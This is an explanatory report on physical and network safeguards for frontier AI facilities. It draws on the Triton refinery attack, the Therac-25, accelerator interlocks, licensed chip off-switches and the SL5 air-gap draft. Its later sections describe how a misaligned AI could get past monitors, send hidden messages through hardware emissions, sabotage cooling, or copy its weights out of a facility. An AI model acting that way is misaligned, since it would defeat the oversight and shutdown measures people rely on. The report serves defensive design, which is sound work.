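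### Layers of protection

The refinery had protections besides its safety controllers. Process plants have several layers of protection between an initial fault and its worst possible outcome. For a vessel of pressurised gas, these include the ordinary control system, the safety instrumented system, and a relief valve that the pressure itself pushes open. If all of these fail, walls to contain a spill and a long distance to the nearest houses reduce the harm.

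Jeffries and colleagues recommend layers of protection analysis, in which engineers list these layers and check whether they are enough. The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe the Saudi refinery or any other plant.

Suppose that something happens to the vessel once every ten years that would cause an accident unless a layer stops it. Engineers call such an event a demand, and its rate here is 0.1 a year. The control layer fails to deal with 1 demand in 10. The safety layer fails 1 time in 100. If only these two layers can prevent the accident, the expected rate is:

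0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

That is one accident every 10,000 years, even though neither layer is especially reliable on its own. The figure for the control layer is realistic in that IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, doesn't let designers claim that an ordinary control system does better than 1 failure in 10.

The chance that both layers fail is the chance that the control layer fails multiplied by the chance that the safety layer fails *when the control layer already has*. The figure of 1 in 100 can be used for the second chance only if a failure of the control layer doesn't make a failure of the safety layer more likely. Engineers call this condition independence. The layers may not be independent if they share a power supply or a network, or if a technician miscalibrates the sensors of both in the same way.

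### One intrusion, two layers

Now suppose that in 5% of demands an intruder has already disabled both layers. Those demands all become accidents:

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 accidents a year

In the other 95% of demands, the layers still fail independently, which adds only 0.000095. The total is about 0.0051 accidents a year, or one every 200 years. This is about fifty times the original figure because the link between the layers has changed, although the equipment in each layer is as reliable as before. When the control layer fails, the safety layer now fails too about 35% of the time, compared with 1% before.

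An engineer might respond by adding a third layer that fails 1 time in 100. How much this helps depends almost entirely on whether the same intrusion can disable it:

| Illustrative design | Accidents a year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Two layers, both disabled by one intrusion in 5% of demands | 0.0051 | 200 years |
| As above, plus a third layer that the intrusion also disables | 0.0050 | 200 years |
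| As above, plus a third layer that the intrusion cannot reach | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |

Another safety controller on the same network would barely reduce the accident rate, while a relief valve would reduce it a hundredfold. Even if the intrusion disabled both layers in only 1 demand in 1,000, the accident rate would double.

Engineers can estimate how often valves and sensors fail from past failures, but nobody has a record from which to estimate the 5% for an attacker. An attacker also chooses when to act, and may be able to create the dangerous condition as well as disable the layers that would deal with it. In that case the demand rate of 0.1 a year is wrong too, and accidents happen as often as such attackers succeed. NIST similarly notes that operators of the large networks that control pipelines and power grids build in a lot of redundancy, which may not be enough against a malicious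 attack. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for finding shared dependencies than for predicting accidents.

At the refinery, the shared dependency was the engineering workstation. It was part of the ordinary control system and was connected to the safety controllers, so anyone who controlled it could interfere with both layers. The published accounts describe tampering only with the safety controllers.

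### Separating the safety system

Existing standards already covered most of what went wrong. Under IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial security, operators group equipment with similar security needs into zones. All traffic between zones must use defined connections, called conduits, that the operator can filter and monitor. At the refinery, the office network, the control system and the safety system would each have been a separate zone. Jeffries and colleagues conclude that the company had not properly separated its safety network.

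NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* recommends a buffer network between the office and the plant, so that all traffic between them passes through services that staff can monitor. Firewalls should restrict outgoing messages as well as incoming ones. Operators may also want a separate login server for OT, which would have made it harder to use a password stolen from the office network on the plant's machines.

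IEC 61511, which covers the safety system itself, is meant to ensure that a failure in the ordinary controls does not stop the safety system from working. A product that combines the two must meet the same requirements as separate ones. NIST notes that safety may require physical separation, with different equipment and cables, where software barriers on shared equipment would otherwise be enough. The failure at Browns Ferry is a good argument for physical separation.

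Separation doesn't have to leave operators without information, since a safety controller can still report its state through a one-way gateway.

### Keys, contractors and manual shutdown

Jeffries and colleagues advise operators to keep controllers out of program mode except during legitimate changes, and to install an alarm that sounds when a safety controller enters it. Such an alarm might have alerted someone to the refinery's unlocked controllers. A key switch that physically disconnects the circuit for loading programs is more secure than one whose position the controller's software reads, because an attacker who has changed the software could make it ignore the key.

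Remote access is often a problem in buildings because contractors maintain so much of the equipment. *OT Security Lessons from the Trenches* (Koranne, 2025) describes weaknesses that the consultancy Kroll found in building controls, including default passwords and poorly protected vendor accounts. In 2021 a hacker got into the systems of a company that serviced the heating and cooling at Boston Children's Hospital, claimed to have access to the hospital's equipment and demanded a ransom from the company, which didn't pay. Koranne recommends a single controlled entry point for all remote users, with a record of every session. Kroll sells this kind of advice, but it is sound, and it applies to the many data centres that let vendors into their internal networks.

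Jeffries and colleagues want a documented plan for what to do while the safety system is out of action, which may involve people watching the process and triggering the emergency shutdown by hand. They also recommend mechanical protection and safety logic built from relays, the subject of the next section, partly so that a plant can keep running safely while staff restore a damaged controller. In 2026, NIST's *Now Available* announced a draft guide on how manufacturers can respond to and recover from an attack on their industrial controls.

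NIST suggests testing recovery plans and mentions tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a disaster. These are cheap and better than nothing, but staff can only guess at details such as how long the batteries will last, which nobody at Strasbourg knew.

Many operators still don't follow the basic advice. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, describes hackers' attacks on water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment should never have been on the internet, had a default password or none, and shared a network with unrelated systems. An industry coalition has called on CISA to set mandatory minimum standards for OT owned by federal agencies, which rely on more than 8,000 buildings. Existing guidance from NIST is voluntary for private companies, including those that run AI data centres.

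### NIST's advice for buildings

Refineries have had safety standards of this kind for decades, while building controls have received less attention. Stouffer (2026) published new advice in *NIST Releases Tips & Tactics for Building Automation & Control System Cybersecurity* on 19 August 2026, the same day that five US agencies warned about attacks on Siemens controllers. Stouffer lists fire alarms, access control, heating, cooling and energy management among the systems at risk, and warns that this risk rises significantly as owners connect building controls to corporate networks and the cloud.

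The advice is a one-page graphic of immediate security steps for building owners with limited resources. A frontier AI company has more resources, so it should treat the graphic as a minimum. NIST (2026) is working on more specific guidance in a multi-year project to identify the protections that different types of building need at different levels of security.

NIST is also revising its main guide. The third revision, from September 2023, is the current final version. NIST released a draft of the fourth on 21 September 2026 and took comments until 30 November. The draft covers building automation in more detail and adds advice on two subjects that matter when an untrusted program is already inside the site.

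Management functions, the software that configures and administers other equipment, need protection. In an AI data centre, the obvious example is the cluster manager. Koranne's related advice for buildings is to keep the tools that manage network separation inside the OT network. By contrast, NVIDIA's DSX Exchange places its broker on the IT side.

The other is zero trust, in which a system checks the identity and permissions of whoever makes a request, even if the request comes from inside the network. A program would no longer be able to reach a coolant valve just because its server was in the same building, but an AI agent with a valid account that had permission to operate the valve still could.

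### Applying the standards to an AI facility

OT security practice, like data centre security, mostly assumes that attackers start outside and work inwards, as the Triton attackers did. Jeffries and colleagues, for example, begin their recommendations with the outer boundary. IEC 62443 grades its protections by the attacker's skill and resources, but an operator still has to decide where the attacker might start.

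The usual boundary around a data centre would put the AI servers inside, with the equipment that needs protecting. An operator could instead put the AI servers in their own zone and configure the facility network to trust them no more than it trusts the internet. The firewalls, gateways and separate login servers would be the same products that a refinery buys. This part of the practice carries over well if the operator redraws the boundary this way.

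The Triton case applies less well to AI agents that help run the building. The intruders at the refinery worked for weeks or months to reach an engineering workstation. An agent that writes or maintains controller programs might have an account on that workstation from its first day. Network zones and passwords would not stop it, because the operator would have given it access.

The physical key is more useful here. If a safety controller accepts a new program only while a person holds the key in position, an AI can't load one just by gaining access to an account. Updates would need someone on site, but safety logic should rarely change. The key doesn't prevent a person from loading a bad program that the AI wrote, so the program should be short enough for an engineer to read in full, and preferably written without the AI.

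An AI might also act faster than the Triton intruders did. The refinery had several weeks between its two shutdowns to find the intruders, but didn't. Booz Allen's AI agents worked in minutes, though only in a laboratory, so an AI facility shouldn't plan on having weeks to investigate its first unexplained trip. It would be safer to cut the AI's access to the facility network immediately and restore it after checking the controllers.

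The intruders searched the refinery's business records to learn how staff had responded to the shutdown. An AI operations agent that reads service tickets and incident reports would have that information as part of its job. Plans for shutting down the AI, and the results of any drills, should be kept where the agent can't read them.

Shutting down a refinery is complicated and hazardous, but a rack in an AI facility is usually just idle without power. Designers can therefore set the facility's interlocks to trip more readily and accept more false alarms, up to a point. Some of the equipment already has a counterpart to the relief valve in the simple circuit breaker, which opens when too much current heats or magnetises the parts inside it. No network message can stop it from opening, but it protects only against electrical faults. No comparable device detects that an AI is misbehaving, so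 people have to judge that themselves and cut the power with switches they can reach.

Triton would allegedly have left the plant looking normal. A controller with altered logic could still show a healthy status, so a status screen is poor evidence that an interlock works. IEC 61511 requires periodic tests of safety functions because parts can fail unnoticed even without an attack. In a data centre, the equivalent would be to wet a leak-detection rope on an idle rack and have someone at the switchgear see whether the breaker opens.

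## Hardwired interlocks: the Therac-25 and particle accelerators

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, relied on software for protections that its predecessor had in hardware. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Research accelerators also produce dangerous radiation, but the laboratories that run them have kept independent interlocks, even where they now use computers for much of the work.

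### What the Therac-25 left out

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the earlier Therac-20 with a French company, CGR. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-20's computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it, and that the machine kept the industry's standard interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of those interlocks.

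The Therac-25 had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over a tumour near the skin. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a metal target, and a filter evened out the resulting X-rays. A turntable held the equipment for both modes. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the beam could reach the patient with nothing to weaken or spread it.

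On older machines, an electromechanical interlock blocked the beam unless the turntable was in position. On the Therac-25, software both moved the turntable and checked its position. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justification.

### Eight seconds in Tyler, Texas

The best-documented overdoses happened at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how an operator there typed "x" for X-ray on 21 March 1986 when she meant "e" for electron. She quickly corrected the entry, the screen displayed "beam ready", and she started the treatment.

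Two parts of the program used the operator's entry separately. One set the strength of the beam and then spent about eight seconds adjusting magnets. The other positioned the turntable. If the operator corrected the mode during those eight seconds, the turntable moved to match, but the beam could keep its X-ray settings. The software did not check for this mismatch.

The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in under a second. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. It also showed an underdose, because the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to continue, and the beam came on again. The patient died five months later. A second patient at the centre received an overdose in the same way on 11 April and died within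 three weeks.

After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator practiced until they could produce it at will. They needed practice because the error appeared only when someone edited the entry fast enough.

### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, students trained on one, and its fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class began. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the trips to the students' unusual ways of editing entries. Leveson and Turner call the error "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20 because independent circuits monitored the electron beam and kept it from turning on when the settings were wrong.

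Accident records rarely allow a comparison this close to a controlled one. The two machines differed in other ways, but they had the same error, and nobody was hurt on the one with hardware protection.

The protection also hid the error. The fuses had been blowing since the university acquired the machine, but nobody knew why until after people had died elsewhere. As at the refinery that Triton's makers attacked, the people nearby had no reason to recognise an unexplained trip as a warning.

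Correcting the error would not have made the Therac-25 safe, because a different software error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective the next month, having concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. AECL's corrections included a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that stops the beam after one pulse of dangerous strength.

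Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They also argue against blaming the accidents on software alone, because AECL had trusted the software too much and investigated the early reports poorly. In February 1986, for example, AECL told the Yakima hospital that the machine could not have caused an earlier patient's injury. Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that, thirty years after the accidents, software still often replaced hardware backups and often controlled those that remained.

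### Doors, keys and searches at SLAC

SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California has a two-mile linear accelerator. People must enter its tunnels for maintenance, and nobody can be there when the beam is on. The 2023 revision of SLAC's *Radiation Safety Systems Technical Basis Document* (1998) sets the strictest rules for areas where someone could receive more than 5 rem in an hour. Five rem is the US annual limit for a radiation worker.

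Every door into an accelerator's restricted area has two switches that detect whether it is closed. If someone opens the door while the beam is on, the accelerator shuts off. Because opening a door removes the danger, people can open most of them from either side in an emergency. Designers of an AI facility don't have this advantage, since opening a door doesn't protect a model's weights.

For a short visit, each person takes a key from a bank of keys and carries it the whole time. The beam can't return until every key is back in the bank, so it stays off while anyone inside has a key, and nobody needs to do a headcount.

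SLAC sometimes opens an area without requiring keys, and operators must then search it before the beam can return. Under one SLAC procedure, each searcher carries a key and the person at the console releases no others. The searchers press buttons to confirm that they have covered the area. The lights then flash, and in most areas a recording tells anyone left behind to press the nearest emergency-off button and leave. The interlocks block the beam until these warnings have finished. SLAC counts the buttons and warnings only as supporting protection, because a search depends on people doing it properly.

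Two separate chains of equipment, each with its own wiring and logic, run from the door switches to the devices that shut off the beam. Either chain can stop the beam. Jefferson Lab, an accelerator laboratory in Virginia, has a similar pair of chains and describes three methods of shutting off its electron beam.

SLAC allows the two chains to share a power source, and losing that power does not disable the protection they provide. SLAC's *Safety Assessment Document* explains that the relays carry current only while the beam is allowed, so a power failure or a cut wire has the same effect as an open door. Engineers call this a trip on loss of signal, and a fail-safe magnetic lock works the same way. The logic at one SLAC accelerator responds within about a tenth of a second, but the heavy equipment that blocks the beam or cuts its power can take up to seven seconds more.

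### Why accelerators now use programmable controllers

*Safeguarding Large Particle Accelerator Research Facility* (Tao, 2022) reports that SLAC built its older systems from relays but now has more than 50 sets of programmable safety controllers. The Triton intruders attacked this same type of equipment.

*Building an Interlock*, by Hakulinen, Havart and colleagues, compares relays with programmable controllers, drawing on experience at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Any competent electrician can understand and repair a relay system. But relays take up a lot of space, need a lot of labour to install and are hard to rewire, so they suit only small, simple logic. Programmable controllers can handle large systems and are easier to change, test and monitor.

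Patching and testing offset some of this convenience. Security patches can be risky, and installing them usually means taking the whole system out of service. Any change to a safety system normally requires a full set of validation tests, which often take days to prepare and carry out.

Ladzinski, Delamare and colleagues describe the access safety system of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator, as a combination of redundant safety controllers and a hardwired relay loop. The relays cover only the most important functions, which keeps their number manageable, and a programming error can't disable them. This design seems the best model for a data centre, where most alarms could go through a controller and a few essential trips could have their own wires.

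SLAC keeps its safety controllers apart from the network that operators use. Bong and Carrone's *LCLS Personnel Protection System Architecture* describes this arrangement at the laboratory's X-ray laser. Operators send commands over the control network to an access controller, which releases keys and doors. The access controller acts on these commands only when a separate wire from the control room carries an enabling signal. A pair of safety controllers behind it, each programmed by a different engineer, decides whether the beam may run.

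The safety controllers report their status over a dedicated network, but nobody can reprogram them through it. Reprogramming them requires a separate cable, which staff disconnect during operation, and any change to the program forces every output into its safe state, which stops the beam. The Triton intruders could load a program at the Saudi refinery because someone had left a key in the wrong position. At the accelerator, they would have needed someone to plug in the cable.

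Tao calls a similar arrangement an "air gap", although data does pass between the access controllers and the safety controllers. The protection comes from limiting what can cross that connection.

Programmable controllers also make it tempting to build long chains of them. In the most demanding case at SLAC, an emergency stop button works only if 11 safety controllers work, or 15 if two beams are running. Tao concludes that meeting the usual reliability standard for an emergency stop would be difficult, perhaps impossible, with such a chain. Relays and direct wiring might help, but they would make the system harder to upgrade, so Tao prefers to add a second shutoff path through an independent system. A data centre's emergency stop would have the same weakness if its signal had to pass through a message broker, a building management system and a breaker controller in turn.

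### Cyber-informed engineering

Accelerator engineers designed their interlocks mainly to guard against accidents. Cyber-informed engineering, developed at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, applies similar thinking to attacks. Engineers using this approach assume that an intruder may get past the passwords and firewalls, and they design the equipment so that the worst outcome still can't happen. The ideal safeguard is a physical one that no digital command can defeat.

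Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a report on a database of such safeguards, defines them more broadly to include controls at the "algorithmic" level as well as the physical one. A limit written into a pump controller's program might count, but it protects the pump only while nobody can rewrite the program.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* gives engineers questions to ask at each stage of a system's life. A related method, described in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), starts by identifying an organisation's most essential processes. The guide is meant to complement existing security standards, which the laboratory is also trying to influence. *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering* (Lampe, 2026), a presentation hosted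 by NIST, covered a gap in the agency's catalogue of security controls and the case for engineering as a response to physical risk.

For a data centre, the method means starting from the damage to prevent and working back to a device that prevents it:

| Damage to prevent | Safeguard | What makes it act | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheated equipment | Thermal cut-out | Heat bends a metal strip or melts a link, which opens a circuit | Slow damage below the trip temperature |
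| Burst coolant pipe | Relief valve | Pressure pushes the valve open | Leaks and blocked flow |
| Overheated cable | Overcurrent breaker | Excess current heats or magnetises a part inside | Any misuse that draws normal current |

These devices respond the same way whether the cause is a technician's mistake, an intruder or an AI. But an operator should check what is installed, because many large breakers now have electronic trip units with adjustable settings, and some of those units accept changes over a network.

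Physical safeguards can also conflict with one another. A mechanical stop that keeps a coolant valve from closing completely could prevent any command from cutting off a rack's coolant, but it would also keep the valve from isolating a leak. A thermal cut-out that opens the rack's breaker would be a better choice, since it protects the chips when the valve is closed and still allows the valve to close fully.

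### What a relay can't sense

Every device in the table responds to a physical quantity, and a model can misbehave without changing any of those quantities. A server sending a model's weights to a thief may draw no more current than one answering customers' questions, and a thermal cut-out will not trip as long as the chips stay cool.

Hardware can enforce some crude limits on an AI, such as a maximum power supply for a room or a data cable that stays unplugged unless two people turn keys. But it takes a person or a program to determine that a model is misbehaving. If a person makes that judgment and presses a button wired to the breakers, the AI can't digitally interfere with any step, though it might still mislead the person. If monitoring software triggers the shutdown, the wiring guarantees only that the power goes off when the software sends the signal.

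An interlock that trips when it loses its signal would solve part of this problem. The monitor could hold a relay closed as long as it detected nothing wrong, so crashing the monitor would stop the servers. But an AI that deceived the monitor would keep running, because the relay would still receive its signal.

An interlock can also fail because its sensors give wrong readings. The Therac-25's sensors gave a low reading because the dose was so high. A coolant sensor could fail in a similar way if a leak left it in air, where it would measure the temperature of the room instead of the hot chips. Placing a second sensor of a different type elsewhere in the cooling loop would reduce this risk.

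### Bypasses, wear and false trips

Technicians sometimes have to bypass an interlock to work on it, and they may forget to restore it. A short wire left across a door switch disables the interlock as completely as malware would, and a network scan won't detect it. SLAC requires its radiation safety officer to review and approve every bypass. In a UK study of major industrial accidents, cited in a Jefferson Lab presentation, poor management of maintenance was the most common underlying cause, ahead of design.

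Relays also wear out. Hakulinen and colleagues give a typical life of one to two million operations, and the contacts can corrode. A safety relay in a data centre might operate only a few times a year, so the greater danger is an unnoticed fault. For faults that only a test would reveal, Rathjen (2025), in *Personnel Interlock*, a presentation from the German accelerator laboratory DESY, gives a maximum interval between tests of one month for the most demanding safety functions and one year for the next level down. He adds that monthly tests are often impractical because they can mean opening an interlocked door between scheduled maintenance periods. Data centre operators would face the same problem with any test that stops a working rack.

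Interlocks that trip on loss of signal are more prone to false alarms, because a loose connector can also trip them. Frequent stops can teach operators to override them, as happened with the Therac-25. A therapist at one clinic reported around 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator in Tyler had learned from such stops to press a key and resume treatment, which the machine allowed up to five times before it required a full reset.

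Leveson recommends making it easy to reach a safe state and hard to reach an unsafe one. An AI facility could let anyone on the floor trip a rack but require a reset by hand, as with the leak relays described earlier. Resetting by hand is slower than pressing a key, so staff would be tempted to bypass any interlock that often tripped falsely.

### Off-switches built into AI chips

Barnett and colleagues included off-switches in chips among the measures governments might use to halt dangerous AI. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design for future chips that would stop working unless someone kept renewing a licence. Whoever renewed the licence could consider how a model was behaving, which no relay can do.

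Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control some simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or the routing of data. The licence would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the chip can't compute.
2. Each block generates a random number, and the chip sends these numbers to an authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of countries.
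3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and adds to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work.

The random numbers prevent anyone from reusing an old licence. To unlock a chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. The main attacker he considers is a secret project with a billion dollars and stolen or diverted chips. An AI that had taken over a cluster manager also could not sign its own licences, but it could keep collecting them until someone told the authoriser to stop.

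The design resembles a trip on loss of signal, because in both cases silence stops the machine. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to chips that are hidden or disconnected. The two differ in speed and in how hard the signal is to fake:

| | Relay that trips on loss of signal | Chip that needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps it running | Current in a wire | An allowance from a signed licence |
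| After the signal stops | Usually trips within a second | Runs until the allowance is gone, possibly for days |
| How to fake the signal | Connect a wire across the contacts | Steal the secret key or alter the chip |
| What stops | Power to the equipment | Computing on that chip |

The delay makes a licence a poor emergency stop. Even at Strasbourg, where almost everything went wrong, cutting the power took less than three hours. Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner but leave less time to repair a lost connection before legitimate work stopped. Petrie favours licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices to deliver new ones in an emergency. Licences that long are better suited to chips that nobody can find than to a building whose breakers staff can reach.

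Losing the secret key would be worse than losing the connection. The matching public key is built into the silicon, so nobody could issue a replacement, and the chips would be permanently useless. Petrie recommends storing encrypted backups in several places. But each backup is another copy that could be stolen, and a thief with the key could issue unlimited licences. He therefore suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

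The blocks could also fail and stop legitimate work. One chip would contain thousands of them, and a fault in any one could spoil the chip's results. The risk at SLAC is the opposite, because a long chain of controllers makes it more likely that the beam will fail to stop. Petrie expects manufacturers to manage faults in the blocks with the methods they already use for other parts of a chip.

The most serious risk is a mass shutdown. If many companies' chips depended on one authoriser, a cyberattack, a legal dispute or a simple mistake there could stop all of them within days, including those serving hospitals. A power cut could stop the chips at a single site faster, because a chip's allowance returns to zero when it loses power. If the site's external connection failed at the same time, as Facebook's did in 2021, staff could restore the electricity and still have no working computers. Splitting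 the job among several authorisers, any of which could renew a licence, would reduce this risk but would also make the chips harder to stop on purpose.

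## Air gaps and the SL5 proposal for frontier AI facilities

An air gap physically separates networks, so a badly written firewall rule can't undo it. The SL5 Standard, a draft from March 2026, proposes an air gap around the computing network of any AI facility that has to withstand attacks by the world's most capable states. This would separate the AI from the internet, but it would separate the AI from the building's breakers, valves and doors only if the operator put the building controls on the other side of the gap.

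### How attacks have crossed air gaps

Stuxnet, a computer worm that became public in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* says that operatives believed to have been working for the US and Israel got a USB device carrying the worm into a Windows computer. The worm spread from there to the controllers that ran the centrifuges and changed the centrifuges' speed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

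In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 15 years of known malware built to attack isolated networks and found 17 families. SecurityWeek reports that all of them used USB drives and attacked only Windows. Four had appeared in 2020. ESET has since described a group, GoldenJackal, that used USB drives to steal files from isolated government computers in Europe as recently as 2024.

This pattern suggests that strict control of USB drives would block the most common route. But the review could count only malware that somebody had found and that set up a hidden channel between the isolated network and the attacker, so it would miss an employee who copied files by hand. The focus on Windows also makes the record more relevant to building controllers, which engineers often program from Windows workstations, than to AI servers, which mostly run Linux.

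Some air gaps fail even when nobody brings in a USB drive. Tenable's *Securing data centers in the agentic AI era* warns that a device managed through the cloud can accidentally connect two isolated networks. Tenable has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells security products, but the consultant's private line at Davis-Besse did much the same thing in 2003.

Stealing data from an air-gapped network usually requires crossing the gap twice, once to get malware in and once to get the data out, but sabotage requires only one crossing because malware can carry its instructions with it, as Stuxnet did. An AI already running inside the gap wouldn't have to cross it to damage something else inside.

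### RAND's five security levels

The name SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them can use the model almost without restriction. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the researchers listed 38 ways to attack an AI developer and estimated how feasible each one was. They then defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

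| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

AI companies don't publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a determined major state.

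The levels are a good measure of how hard a model is to steal, but they weren't designed to measure what a model can do to its own building, so a facility could in principle reach SL5 with its AI servers connected to its coolant valves.

### The SL5 network and its enclaves

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the standard. Its acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the draft on 4 June but kept it at version 0.1.

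The SL5 proposal is designed to defend against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its main user would be a company close to automating its own AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. An air gap is more practical than it sounds because such a model could do much of its work without serving customers over the internet.

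The proposed SL5 Network would have no connection to any outside network. It could still cover several sites, including offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product wouldn't expose the traffic.

Inside this network, Weight Enclaves would hold the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave would be a smaller isolated network occupying a single building. Only software that the company had tested and cryptographically signed could run there, and nobody could write code interactively. Experiments designed by AI models would run outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the wider SL5 Network. Code in these environments wouldn't need a full human review, because that requirement would make research extremely slow.

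### A limit on outgoing data

The draft also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. This works because model weights are very large, on the scale of terabytes according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* by the US think tank IAPS.

Thiergart and colleagues don't propose a number for the limit. If it were a million bits a second, copying out a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Over an ordinary office connection, a thousand times faster, it would take a little over two hours. The limit holds even if nobody notices the theft, although a thief who compressed the weights or took only part of them would need less time.

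The same limit would allow roughly 30,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 copies of a model writing 50 tokens a second each. A company running many thousands of copies would exceed it. The draft suggests sending out only the model's conclusions, without its reasoning, or having the model write high-level plans for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out.

The bandwidth limit does not protect building equipment. A command to open a breaker might be 200 bytes long and would pass through in less than two milliseconds. Restricting commands requires separate controls on what a message can do.

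### Red Zones and Black Zones

All the equipment on the SL5 Network would be in Red Zones, built to selected US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. A Red Zone would have continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding would keep radio signals in, and all equipment would be wired, with no cameras or microphones for video calls. In the enclaves, the racks holding sensitive models would also have their own shielding. One reason given is that an advanced model might vary its hardware's electromagnetic emissions to send a hidden message.

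The draft calls for vestibules with interlocking doors at both entrances and exits, much like the military ones described earlier. It doesn't specify how the doors should operate in a fire, so a designer would have to reconcile them with the rules on free exit.

Two authorised people would have to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels could enter without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors, would need an escort with that clearance beside them throughout the visit, and everything they did would have to be logged.

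Any area without a network path to protected information is a Black Zone, which can be in the same building.

### Cooling, power and fire suppression in the draft

The draft covers building equipment in only a few places. Ducts, power cables and fire-suppression pipes must not leave gaps in a Red Zone's walls, a requirement that the SL5 Task Force kept in June. Power conditioning must stop outsiders from learning about the computers' work by analysing the power lines. An appendix lists the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression between separate Red Zones as an open question. The draft does not cover who or what may operate a breaker, a coolant valve or a gas release.

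The finished standard may still cover them. The draft is a set of additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and it covers only measures that take years to prepare. The catalogue already includes fire protection, temperature control and an emergency power shut-off, and the full SL5 standard is supposed to build on government baselines drawn from it. But the catalogue's shut-off control is mainly about making the switch easy to reach and preventing unauthorised use. It doesn't deal with software that might stop an authorised person's command from working.

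The zone rules may do more for building safety than the few lines about utilities. Any system with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone. A building management system (BMS) that exchanges messages with the cluster manager, as in NVIDIA's design, would arguably have such access. The operator would then have to either cut the connection or bring the BMS and its controllers into a Red Zone, which is difficult for controllers on rooftop chillers. Thiergart and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and an operator could read the rule more narrowly, so a future version should state it explicitly.

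### Misaligned models as insiders

The draft describes AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the facility as "a distinct form of insider threat". It defers measures specific to such models until later versions, on the grounds that defences against states and against misaligned models overlap substantially.

This is largely right for theft, because an air gap, signed software and a limit on outgoing data make the weights harder to remove, whoever is trying. The overlap is smaller for sabotage. A foreign agent who wants to shut down the cooling must first get into the facility, and most of the draft's measures make that harder. A misaligned model is already on the servers, so the remaining obstacle is whatever separates them from the cooling.

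The draft's security goals also include keeping the models available, which means guarding against a saboteur who cuts the power. An emergency shutdown also cuts the power, so a standard that covered misaligned models would have to protect the power supply from outsiders while ensuring that staff could switch it off.

### Building controls inside the gap

An operator could put the BMS and its controllers on the SL5 Network with the servers. If coolant leaked inside a tray, the cluster manager could then signal the BMS to isolate the rack. The two systems could exchange readings freely, and no hacker on the internet could reach either one directly.

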